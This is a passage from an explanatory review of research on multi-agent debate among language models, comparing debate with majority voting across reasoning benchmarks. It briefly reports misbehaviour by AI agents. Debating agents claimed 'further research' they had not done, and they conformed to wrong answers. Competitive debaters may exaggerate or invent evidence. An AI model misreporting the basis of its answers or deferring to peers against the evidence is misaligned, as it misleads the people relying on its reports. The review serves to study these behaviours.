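Another of their examples shows that revision can be gradual. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly found 595 gems, while the other guessed at the number of rubies and got a total of 225. In the second round, the mistaken agent adopted the right number of rubies, 140, but kept its faulty formula for the emeralds and answered 560. In the third round, it wrote that it agreed with the other agent and switched to 595. It's hard to tell from the exchange whether it had found its mistake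 or just deferred to the other agent.

### One debater objects and a judge decides

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, built disagreement into the procedure. Their design has two debaters and a judge, which by default are all instances of the same model:

1. The affirmative debater gives an answer and a reason for it.
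2. The negative debater reads this, disagrees as its prompt requires, and offers its own answer.
3. The judge reads the debate so far and decides whether a correct solution has emerged. If so, the debate ends.
4. Otherwise the debaters speak again in the same order, each with the whole history in view. If they reach the limit on rounds, the judge picks an answer from the history.

On the circle puzzle, the affirmative debater divided one circumference by the other and got 3. The negative debater objected that circle A makes an extra turn by travelling around circle B, and the judge accepted the negative debater's answer of 4. When the model instead reviewed its own first answer, it wrote that it had understood the problem and used the right formula, and it kept its answer of 3.

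The team also varied how strongly the prompts called for disagreement on a translation task, and a moderate setting worked best. When the prompt required the debaters to disagree on every point, they did so almost all the time, but the translations were worse. Forcing the debate to continue after the first round also lowered the quality, and letting the judge decide when to stop gave the best results.

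*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests a version of this design in which one debater defends an answer supplied in its prompt, the other has to disagree, and a moderator chooses.

### Degeneration of thought

Liang and colleagues designed their debate to solve a problem they called degeneration of thought. They argued that once a model becomes confident in an answer, even a wrong one, it can't produce new ideas by reflecting on its own. This resembles response collapse, except that the repetition occurs within one conversation rather than across fresh samples.

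To measure it, they took questions that the model had got wrong when reasoning step by step. The model then either reflected on its answer repeatedly or took part in a debate. At each step, they judged by hand whether the new position opposed the previous one, and averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement was low under self-reflection and much higher in debate.

The low figure for self-reflection is reasonable evidence that the model was stuck on these questions. The comparison with debate is weaker evidence because one debater's prompt called for disagreement, so a high score for debate partly shows that the model followed instructions.

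Models don't always keep their first answers, either. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-3.5 to look for problems in its own answers and try again. On GSM8K, it kept its original answer about three-quarters of the time. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, it abandoned so many correct answers that its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. A tendency to keep first answers can't explain that drop. Huang and colleagues concluded that models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct, and a debater or judge built from the same model could well have the same weakness.

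Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate* that debate often fails to solve the problem because the agents tend to use the same reasoning methods.

### Du and colleagues' results

The main experiments used GPT-3.5 with three agents and two rounds. The table gives the percentage scores from the version published in 2024. In the reflection column, a single agent reviews its own answer once.

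| Task | One agent | Reflection | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Valid chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | none | 73.8 |

These figures differ from those in the 2023 preprint, which first drew attention to the method. In the preprint, voting scored 69.0% on arithmetic, and the three factual tasks at the bottom of the table had no voting baseline. Voting used only three answers, while debate used six responses. For the published version, Du and colleagues increased the vote to six answers and added voting baselines for exam questions and chess. Debate's lead over voting on arithmetic shrank from 12.8 points to 6.8. The biographies still have no voting baseline because no two of them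 match.

Comparing the two methods at six responses each is fairer, though not exact. On GSM8K, the vote generated about 660 tokens per question and the debate about 524. These counts leave out the text the agents read, and each debater has to read the other agents' answers as well as the question.

Most of the differences between voting and debate are small relative to the noise. The GSM8K test had 100 problems, so 85% against 81% is a difference of four problems. The standard errors are 3.5 and 3.9 points, so the one-standard-error ranges overlap, as they do for the exam questions. The ranges don't overlap on arithmetic, but if the two scores are treated as independent, the gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The difference is clearest in chess, where the gap is about 2.3 times its standard error.

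Debate also beat the vote on two further samples of GSM8K problems, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Over all three samples, debate solved 250 of 300 problems and the vote solved 233. However, when Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the full test set of 1,319 problems, a vote over the same number of responses did better than debate.

A test with larger groups gives better evidence that debate does something a vote can't. Du and colleagues compared ten agents debating for two rounds (20 responses) with a vote over 50 answers. Debate scored four points higher on each of three tasks: 96% to 92% on arithmetic, 89% to 85% on GSM8K and 71% to 67% on the exam questions. On the exam questions, 50 votes scored the same as six, so adding votes seems to have stopped helping there. If the four-point gain is real, the debate must have changed some answers that the model would normally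 settle on.

The agents also seem to have used one another's reasoning. When they saw only the other agents' final answers, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.5% on arithmetic, from 85.0% to 81.6% on GSM8K and from 71.1% to 63.0% on the exam questions. The lower exam score was no better than that of one agent working alone.

### Agreement among the agents

Du and colleagues described their agents as relatively "agreeable", perhaps because models are trained to follow instructions and please human raters. The agents almost always converged on one answer, with a final consensus rate of about 89% on arithmetic, GSM8K and the exam questions, and 96% on chess.

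Consensus rates were higher than accuracy. If the consensus rate is the share of debates that ended unanimously, 89.2% of the debates on exam questions ended in agreement but only 71.1% produced the right answer, so in at least 18% every agent agreed on a wrong answer. By the same arithmetic, at least half of the chess debates ended with every agent supporting an invalid move.

The agents agreed faster when the prompt had them update their answers "based off the opinion of other agents" than when it had them use those opinions as additional advice. After three rounds on GSM8K, consensus was 96.1% with the first wording and 92.3% with the second. Agreement took longer with the second wording, but the answers were more accurate.

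Agents could also give poor reasons for changing their minds. In a debate about where the computer scientist Tomas Lozano-Perez was born, one agent answered Spain and the other Cuba. After one exchange both answered Cuba and attributed this to "further research", although they had only read each other's responses. Cuba was correct, but the paper notes that when facts were uncertain, agents converged on the same answer whether or not it was right.

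However, when many copies of the model gave the same answer from the start, Du and colleagues found it very difficult to get an agent to change it through argument. This is a problem for debate as a remedy for response collapse. Debate may settle questions that the model answers inconsistently, but a wrong answer that appears in nearly every sample is the hardest to change, and voting can't correct it either.

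### Liang and colleagues' results

Liang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on puzzles like the one about the circles, chosen because the obvious answer is wrong. On 200 of these, the model alone was right 26.0% of the time, self-consistency 29.5% and debate 37.0%. Debate solved 15 more problems than self-consistency. The first version of the paper, from May 2023, used only 50 problems, and debate solved three more than self-consistency. The larger set is more convincing, but it includes hand-made variations on existing puzzles, so it provides fewer than 200 independent tests.

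It is also unclear whether the vote used a comparable amount of compute. The debate generated about 2.5 times as much text as a single chain of reasoning, but the paper's compute comparison leaves out self-consistency.

A bigger concern is that the puzzles suit the method, because a procedure that always raises an objection has an advantage when the first answer is usually wrong. The translation task suits it too, since it consisted of Chinese sentences containing a word whose literal translation is wrong, such as one that literally means "eat up an enemy division" and should read "destroy". In 200 debates, a GPT-3.5 judge chose the negative side 104 times and the affirmative side 87 times, with nine ties. With GPT-4 in all three roles, the split was 124 to 67. Liang and colleagues believe this preference for the negative side contributed significantly to the improvement.

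The same preference could do harm on ordinary questions, where the first answer is more often right, but the evidence conflicts. When Du and colleagues ran the judge-based design on their own tasks, it scored 51.5% on arithmetic, 61.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% on the exam questions, well below a single agent on all three. Liang and colleagues reported that their debate raised accuracy on GSM8K from 70.2% with one chain of reasoning to 73.8%. Du and colleagues were testing a rival method and may not have implemented it in the best way, while Liang and colleagues' comparison had no voting baseline.

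The paper's main evidence for the divergent thinking in its title is a diversity score on the translations, which was 19.3 for self-reflection and 49.7 for debate. The score is 100 minus Self-BLEU, so it rises as two texts share less of their wording. For self-reflection, it compares the model's first translation with its revised one. For debate, it compares the affirmative side's translation with the negative side's. A debater prompted to disagree can hardly repeat its opponent's translation, so much of the difference in scores comes from the set-up.

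The score also measures diversity only within a single debate, and the judge then picks one translation. The agents ran at temperature 0, so repeating the debate would probably have produced much the same exchange and the same final translation. Neither team measured diversity across runs.

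## Does debate add anything to a vote over independent answers?

In debates of the kind Du and colleagues designed, agents first answer independently, then discuss their answers, and the final answer is chosen by vote. A vote on the first answers alone would remove some errors, so a debate can beat a single agent even if the discussion contributes nothing. Showing that the discussion helps requires comparing the debate with a vote over independent answers, ideally as many as the whole debate produces.

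### Taking the vote before the debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a vote on the agents' first answers with the result of debate. It used five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks: arithmetic, GSM8K, exam questions in medicine and in formal logic, two tests of common sense, and a test of which chatbot response people preferred. The debates ran for two, three or five exchanges. Agents read all the others' answers in one design and only some of them in another, while in a third a central agent combined the answers. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks. For debate, it shows the best of the nine set-ups for each model.

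| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

The comparison is biased towards debate in two ways. Picking the best of nine set-ups after seeing the results inflates debate's score, and even the shortest debate produced 15 answers, compared with five for the vote.

The results behind these averages differ by task, though. Qwen's vote came out ahead because of the two mathematics benchmarks. It got 99 of 100 arithmetic questions right, against 76 for the best debate, and scored 94.0% on GSM8K, against 88.7%. On the other five benchmarks, the same debate matched or beat the vote, but its combined lead was only 16 questions out of about 1,300. With Llama, the vote beat the best debate on six of the seven benchmarks. Larger models showed little difference between the two methods. With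 three GPT-4 agents, voting and debate scored within two percentage points of each other on four benchmarks.

Earlier papers may have found larger gains from debate partly because of their methods for extracting answers. Choi and colleagues told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format. On GSM8K, Qwen then scored 87.1% alone, 88.7% with debate and 94.0% with a vote. When they used Du and colleagues' extraction method instead, the three scores were 66.2%, 75.3% and 67.0%, which put debate well ahead of the vote. A right answer that the program can't extract counts as wrong, and debate gives each agent more chances to write its answer in a form the program can extract. Du and colleagues tested a different model, so this problem may not have affected their own results.

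### Why discussion might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a simple mathematical model. An agent holds a count for each possible answer, and the counts represent its beliefs. If the right answer has count α and all the counts add up to S, the agent gives the right answer with probability p = α/S. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts, then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of the right answer is α/S.)

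When the agent reads its peers' answers, it adds one to the count of an answer each time that answer appears. If it reads n answers and c of them are right, its new belief in the right answer is

p′ = (α + c) / (S + n)

Now suppose that the agents it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Then the expected value of c is np. Since α = Sp,

E[p′] = (Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In this model, an agent's belief is a martingale, so debate moves it up or down, but the changes average out to zero.

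Take an agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads three answers from peers with the same counts. (The paper lets an agent's own previous answer be one of those it reads.)

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New counts | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 3, 5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4, 4 | 0.5 |
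| 2 | 0.432 | 5, 3 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 6, 2 | 0.75 |

Multiplying each new belief by its probability and adding the results gives 0.024 + 0.144 + 0.270 + 0.162 = 0.6, the belief the agent started with.

An individual session can still move towards agreement. If all three peers were right, the agent's belief is now 0.75, and the next round starts from there. Agents that have read the same answers share the same new counts, so the chance that two of them agree rises from 52% to about 54% after one round in this example. Agents with weaker initial beliefs converge much faster. With starting counts of 0.3 and 0.2, three right answers raise the belief from 0.6 to 0.94, and three wrong ones lower it to 0.09. The group can therefore approach consensus within a round or two, with roughly the same chance of being right as one agent had at the start.

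This matters for the final vote, which works best on independent answers. With beliefs of 0.6, a vote among three agents is right 64.8% of the time before they read each other's answers. After one round, that falls to 64.2% with the larger counts and 61.9% with the smaller ones. As the agents approach complete agreement, the vote becomes no more accurate than one agent's answer. In this model, then, debate weakens the vote's tendency to amplify the agents' usual answer, which makes the vote slightly less accurate on questions where they lean towards the right answer and slightly more accurate where they lean towards the wrong one.

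### Where real debates depart from the model

The model leaves out the content of the arguments. In it, an agent updates the same way whether a peer supplies a careful argument or a guess, so the proof that debate adds nothing excludes by assumption the reasoning that debate is meant to add. Du and colleagues' agents did worse when they saw final answers without the reasoning, which suggests that the content has some effect.

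The result also holds only for some arrangements of agents. It holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when three agents are arranged in a line and each reads only its neighbours. Choi and colleagues calculate that if all three start with even beliefs and only the agent at one end answers correctly, their beliefs in the correct answer become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent then reads agents whose average belief differs from its own, so its expected belief changes.

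Their own measurements fit the model only roughly. They recorded the average accuracy of the five Qwen agents after each round, before any vote. In medicine it stayed at 80% for five rounds, and on one of the common-sense tests it rose by a point. But it fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. Some drift is expected on the formal-logic set because it has only 126 questions. Yet even if every debate on it ended in unanimity, the standard error of the average would be about 4.5 points, half the size of the fall. The fall is somewhat less surprising given that it is one of the largest changes among 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

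A more direct test on formal logic supports the model. The team took debates that had reached a given round and ran the next round five times from that point, using the design in which agents read only some of their peers' responses. Across six such tests, average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points, and it rose in five.

The largest change may have come before the first recorded round, since the per-round figures appear to start after the first exchange. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent scored 81.4%, but the debating agents averaged 54.0% in the first recorded round. On GSM8K the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. If Choi and colleagues scored single and debating agents in the same way, reading other agents' answers made individual agents a good deal worse at mathematics, which we wouldn't expect from a martingale. They also tested debates that push agents towards right answers, and these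 did better than ordinary debates.

### Corrections and lost majorities

An average can also stay the same while many individual answers change. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, counted these changes in debates among three copies of one model. The agents followed Du and colleagues' procedure, answering multiple-choice questions and then revising their answers over three rounds. A debate counted as a correction if the majority answer was wrong at first and right at the end, and as a lost majority if it was right at first and wrong at the end.

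For example, three copies of GLM-4.6, a Chinese model that they ran with its reasoning switched off, debated 200 questions from MMLU-Pro:

| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First majority right | 146 | 6 (lost majorities) | 152 |
| First majority wrong | 5 (corrections) | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%, a difference of one question, although 11 majority answers had changed between right and wrong. On GPQA, 21 of Mistral Small 4's majority answers changed from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, which raised its accuracy by half a percentage point.

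The table also shows why it gets harder for debate to raise accuracy as models improve. The GLM agents corrected 10.4% of wrong majorities and lost 3.9% of right ones, so a wrong majority was 2.6 times as likely to change as a right one. Accuracy still fell because there were 3.2 times as many right majorities as wrong ones. A group that starts at 95% accuracy has 19 right majorities for every wrong one, so debate helps only if wrong majorities are more than 19 times as likely to change as right ones.

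Li and colleagues found that groups lost a correct majority in 253 of 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro. For the 6,525 debates with locally run models, they calculated the effect of keeping each group's first majority instead. This would have saved 251 correct majorities but lost 804 corrections. Debate therefore raised accuracy by 8.5 points over a vote on the three first answers, which looks like a strong reply to Choi and colleagues.

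Most of the gain came from two models, however:

| Model | Debates | Lost majorities | Corrections | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 86 | 98 | +0.6 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 | 174 | +2.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 | 461 | +19.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 | 71 | +34.0 points |

Without the two Qwen models, the gain is 1.8 points. Qwen3-8B's first answers were also oddly poor, with a majority that was right on only 28% of questions, against 45% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. In a separate part of the study, Qwen3-8B answered about 60% of 188 difficult questions correctly. The two sets of questions may differ, but many of the 71 corrections could be repairs to unfinished or unreadable first answers. Similarly, debate raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 56.1% to 74.7% on GPQA, but the program had found no valid first majority in 40 of those 198 debates.

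The share of right majorities that were lost varied widely between model families. It was 0% for DeepSeek, 0.3% for Google's models, 1.5% for OpenAI's and 2.2% for Anthropic's, but 8.5% for Meta's Llama, 10.2% for Microsoft's Phi and 25.1% for Qwen. Several families had only one model in the comparison. The Qwen figure is misleading because four of the six Qwen models ran with reasoning on and apparently hit a limit on response length before stating an answer. When Li and colleagues reran those four with reasoning off, the models lost between 2.4% and 6.5% of right majorities, which brings the Qwen average down to about 4%.

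Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, about 70%, but Llama lost correct majorities four times as often, so a high revision rate does not by itself indicate a problem. The exact ratio is unreliable because Sonnet lost only two correct majorities.

### Revising without reading anyone else

An agent might correct its answer simply because it gets another attempt. To test this, Li and colleagues saved the first answers to each question and continued from them in two ways. In one, the agents debated as usual. In the other, which they call private revision, each agent received the same debate prompt but saw only its own previous response. Both versions used the same number of model calls.

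Private revision did worse in all 12 multiple-choice comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.8 points. Much of this difference came from ties. If three agents give three different answers, there is no majority, which the study counted as wrong. Agents that read one another's answers can settle such a split, but agents working alone usually can't. When the researchers instead gave each tie the score that a random choice would earn, private revision ranged from 1.6 points worse to 0.4 points better and remained reliably worse in seven of the 12 comparisons. Reading peers' answers therefore seems to help a little beyond breaking ties.

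Models that reason at length before answering showed the same pattern. In all 11 tests, debate produced both corrections and lost majorities, and private revision ended with fewer right answers than debate, clearly so in seven. Much of the benefit again came from resolving ties. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, rose from 69.2% to 73.3% on MMLU-Pro, a gain of 81 questions. Only 35 of these came from corrections outnumbering lost majorities, and the other 46 came from groups that were undecided at first. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, lost 87 right majorities and corrected 42 wrong ones. Its accuracy stayed at 47.2% only because debate resolved enough ties correctly to make up the difference.

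### Comparing at equal cost

A larger vote would also break most of these ties. Three agents that each answer once and revise three times write 12 responses, so the natural comparison for Li and colleagues' debates is a vote over 12 independent answers. Their main calculation instead uses the agents' three initial answers.

A vote over 12 answers can be much more accurate than a vote over three. On a question with two possible answers, where each sample is right 60% of the time, a vote over three is right 65% of the time and a vote over 12 is right 75% of the time, with ties broken at random. That gain exceeds the 8.5 points in the replay, without any debate. But when the model's usual answer is wrong, a larger vote does worse than a small one. Whether debate would have beaten the larger vote therefore depends on the mix of questions, and Li and colleagues did not run that comparison. Private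 revision matches the number of calls, but it uses them to revise three answers repeatedly before a vote over those three.

Comparing debate and voting at 12 responses each still somewhat favors debate, because debaters also have to read the responses. If each of three agents reads all three current responses in each of three rounds, the group reads 27 responses in addition to the 12 it writes. Five agents would read 25 responses per round. Models process text faster than they write it, so this reading doesn't triple the time required, but a vote needs none of it.

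The broadest comparison is by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, also titled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They tested five debate methods, including Du and colleagues' and Liang and colleagues', with four models on nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Each debate used about six model calls. No method significantly beat a single chain of reasoning in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and Liang and colleagues' method did so in none.

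With GPT-4o-mini, self-consistency, which takes a vote over independent answers, scored highest on five of the seven benchmarks where answers could be counted. Debate methods scored highest on the other two, competition mathematics (75.9% against 74.0%) and a collection of human exams (68.9% against 67.1%). When the researchers allowed more tokens, self-consistency improved, while the debate methods either failed to improve steadily or stayed behind self-consistency when using a similar number of tokens.

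Part of the single-agent baseline's advantage over debate came from its prompt, which told the model to think step by step. The agents in Du and colleagues' design received no such instruction. On MMLU, the instruction alone raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 65.3% to 80.7%, while debate without it scored 74.7%. Adding the instruction to the debates consistently improved them. The prompt can't explain the whole gap, however, because three of the other methods already used step-by-step reasoning and still rarely beat the baseline.

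Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of a single agent's answers each method corrected and how many it spoiled. Liang and colleagues' method and two others corrected many and spoiled many. Du and colleagues' method changed fewer answers, so it corrected and spoiled fewer. Zhang and colleagues print one debate that shows how arbitrary a change can be. Asked what someone having fun feels, two agents chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, all three switched, so the majority answer became "laughter". Neither side had offered new evidence, and under the count model, the opposite change would be more likely.

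In one case, a debate method clearly outperformed its baseline. AgentVerse solved 85.6% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 78.1% for a single chain of reasoning. But AgentVerse runs the programs its agents write and shows them the results, so the agents had information that the baseline lacked.

According to the critique, debate between different models still has promise. When each agent in Du and colleagues' method drew at random on GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, the method averaged 76.7%, a relative improvement of 6.4% over the average of debates using only one of the models. But comparison with the better model is a harder test, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks with one chain of reasoning and no debate.

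### A reply in defence of debate

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, accept that common forms of debate often do worse than simpler methods, and attribute this to the instructions given to the agents. In a competitive debate, each side tries to convince a judge, so it may exaggerate or invent evidence. In a debate that aims at consensus, the agents may drop a disagreement that would have exposed an error. In their collaborative alternative, each debater looks for evidence the other has missed, supports its claims with exact quotations that a program checks, points out weaknesses in its own case and states its confidence. A judge then decides. If the debaters agree at the start, the procedure skips the debate.

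The paper also gives a game-theoretic argument. If debaters care only about winning, there is always a possible outcome in which their messages carry no information about the truth and the judge does best to ignore them. The paper then proves that collaborative debate is at least as good as the other kinds. But the experiments are better evidence than this proof, because it compares the worst possible outcome of competitive debate with the best possible outcome of collaborative debate and assumes that collaborating agents want to inform the judge.

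Most of these use ReaLMistake, a benchmark in which a model has to decide whether another model's response contains a mistake. This is a plausible place for debate to help, because different models tend to miss different mistakes. For the pairs tested, a perfect way of choosing between two models' verdicts would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's errors. The main measure is F2, which combines precision P (the share of flagged responses that really contain a mistake) and recall R (the share of mistakes that the system flags) and gives more weight to recall:

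F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 81.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, and Llama-3.1-70B averaged 77.3. Together they scored 83.5 in collaborative debate, 82.1 in Du and colleagues' form of debate and 62.1 in competitive debate. When GPT-4o-mini was paired with the weaker Mistral Small, collaborative debate scored 79.4, which was better than the other forms of debate with that pair but below GPT-4o-mini alone.

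At equal cost, the collaborative debate beat self-consistency with either GPT-4o-mini or Llama. It also beat a vote that pooled samples from both models, whose score had levelled off at about 82 by the 28th call. This result is the most direct answer to the critics, because the vote used the same two models and more calls than the debate. The size of the lead is uncertain. The debate scored 86.3 in a single run at temperature 0, but its average over ten runs at temperature 1 was only 1.5 points above the vote's plateau.

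A system can also get a high F2 by flagging nearly everything. The precision and recall figures here are derived from the published scores for the run at temperature 0. On responses that contained mathematics problems, the debate caught essentially every mistake, but only 64% of the responses it flagged had one. GPT-4o-mini alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 66%, so the debate's higher F2 came with more false alarms. The improvement looks more real on a task about whether questions are answerable, where recall rose from 78% to 90% and precision from 64% to 65%.

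Debate did not have the same advantage on easy mathematics. On GSM8K, a collaborative debate between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.0% to 90.6%, depending on the number of calls, and self-consistency with Qwen alone scored 90.4% to 91.4%. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 much harder competition problems, the debate scored 20% with 16 calls and Qwen scored 13.3%, a difference of only two problems. Chen and colleagues attribute the GSM8K result to a lack of room for improvement. Another possible reason is that debaters checking a response against a given text can quote passages for the judge to verify, but an arithmetic problem has no such text.

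### When each result holds

Voting is hard to beat when the agents are copies of one model, their answers are short enough to count and their wrong answers rarely agree. Each new sample is then a fresh attempt, whereas an answer revised during debate depends on the answers the agent has just read. Arithmetic fits these conditions closely, and voting had its largest lead there in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

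Debate is most likely to improve on a vote when the participants can add information, either because they are different models of comparable ability or because they can run a program or quote a source. It can also help when the first answers are few, tied or unfinished, as many of Li and colleagues' appear to have been, but in those cases more samples or a longer response limit might help as much with less computation.

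For response collapse, the questions that matter are those where the model's usual answer is wrong, because adding votes only makes that answer more likely to win. The count of 804 corrections does not separate these from questions the model usually gets right but where most of the first three samples happened to be wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time on a two-answer question, three agents will still produce a wrong majority in 35% of attempts, and a debate that corrects it only recovers the model's usual answer. Researchers could separate the two cases by sampling each question a few hundred times to find the usual answer, then counting corrections only where that answer is wrong.

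## Why do debating models agree on wrong answers?

Three copies of a model might all finish a debate on the circle puzzle with the wrong answer, 3, for different reasons. They may share a misconception that led them to make the same mistake before the debate began. Or one agent may have found the right answer, 4, and dropped it out of conformity, because the other two said 3. It may also have dropped 4 through persuasion, because another agent gave a fluent but faulty derivation of 3.

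Shared misconceptions, conformity and persuasion all lead to the same final answers, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. A shared misconception shows in the agents' first answers. Conformity should occur even when agents see one another's answers without any reasons, and it should grow with the number of agents on one side. To test for persuasion, researchers can keep the number of agents on each side fixed and change the arguments. Most experiments change several of these factors at once.

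### Misconceptions that agents share

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, describe debate as repeated guessing about hidden ideas, which they call latent concepts. A model reads a question, infers the concept behind it and writes a response that expresses that concept. In a debate, it also infers the concept from the responses z₁ to zₙ of the previous round. The probability that an agent writes a new response z to question x is then proportional to

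Σ_θ P(z | θ) P(x | θ) P(θ) × Π_j P(z_j | θ)

The sum runs over all concepts θ, and the probabilities are the agent's own. The first three factors determine what the agent would write by itself, so a misconception enters through them. The product at the end represents the influence of the other agents. It can be large because many responses favour the same concept, as in conformity, or because one response favours it very strongly, which is closer to persuasion.

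Suppose an agent on its own considers the right concept three times as likely as a wrong one, and each mistaken response is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. After the agent sees one mistaken response, its odds for the right concept fall from 3:1 to 3:2. After two, they are 3:4, so the agent now favors the wrong concept. After ten, they are 3:1,024.

The odds shift so quickly because the framework assumes that, once the concept is known, each response is independent of the question and of the other responses. If ten copies of one model repeat the same mistake, they therefore count as ten independent pieces of evidence. An ideal reasoner would not count them this way, but a language model might. In Choi and colleagues' model, by contrast, each answer only adds to a count.

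Estornell and Liu prove three main results about this process:

- As the number of identical agents grows, the concept they find most likely stops changing between rounds. They call this an echo chamber.
- As the number of similar responses grows, the concept behind them comes to determine what an agent writes, and the question itself and any dissenting responses lose their influence.
- Expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception, meaning a wrong concept that seems to them to explain more than half of the relevant questions better than the right one does.

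The first two results describe what happens as the number of agents grows without limit, so they don't show how strong the effect is with three or six.

In one of the paper's examples, several models answered a question about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads". They all connected it with West Virginia but confused West Virginia with Virginia, so they all got the question wrong and none was able to object. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a harmless example of how alike copies of a model can be. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

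Estornell and Liu tested for an echo chamber directly by showing models eleven responses and varying how many of them supported a chosen answer. The models repeated that answer more often as its support grew. But each response came with a justification, so more supporters also meant more arguments, and the test can't show whether the models were conforming to the majority or being persuaded by the arguments.

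### Pruning and rewriting the responses

The same paper tests three interventions, which change the set of responses before the agents read it:

1. Quality pruning keeps the responses closest in content to the question.
2. Diversity pruning keeps the responses that differ most from one another.
3. Misconception refutation asks a model to list the errors in each response and then correct them with as few changes as possible.

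Nobody can observe the concepts themselves, so the two pruning steps compare embeddings instead. The full method applies all three steps in this order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six copies of GPT-3.5 after ten rounds.

| Benchmark | One agent | Ordinary debate | All three steps | Quality pruning only | Diversity pruning only | Refutation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
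| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 80 | 84 | 85 | 84 | 84 | 83 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 73 | 74 | 79 | 73 | 72 | 75 |
| Common false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | 61 | 63 | 69 | 62 | 58 | 65 |
| Arithmetic | 53 | 88 | 93 | 86 | 85 | 92 |

Estornell and Liu prove that diversity pruning, which keeps the most unusual responses, makes a group less likely to settle on a misconception that at least half of its members share. Used alone, however, pruning scored lower than ordinary debate in 13 of 16 comparisons across four models, and higher in only one. This may be because the majority is usually right, so pruning discards good answers more often than bad ones.

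Refutation alone beat ordinary debate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. On arithmetic, it accounted for nearly all of GPT-3.5's gain, and embeddings carry little information about whether a calculation is right. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a model check each response, which takes extra calls. The paper doesn't compare the method with a debate or a vote that uses the same number of calls.

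### Mixed groups that lose accuracy

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put stronger and weaker models in the same debate. The models debated in groups of three, following Du and colleagues' procedure with two rounds of revision. The table compares a vote on the first answers with a vote after the debate, averaged over five runs of 100 questions. Most standard errors are between 1 and 4 points.

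| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral-7B | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

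Across the seven mixed groups, debate lowered accuracy by an average of 3.4 points on CommonsenseQA and 3.2 on MMLU, and raised it by 0.4 on GSM8K. Wynn and colleagues emphasize that a weaker agent can lower the accuracy of a stronger majority, as Mistral seems to have done with two Llama agents. But accuracy can also fall when all the agents are the same model. It fell in six of the nine comparisons with copies of one model and in 15 of the 21 with mixed groups.

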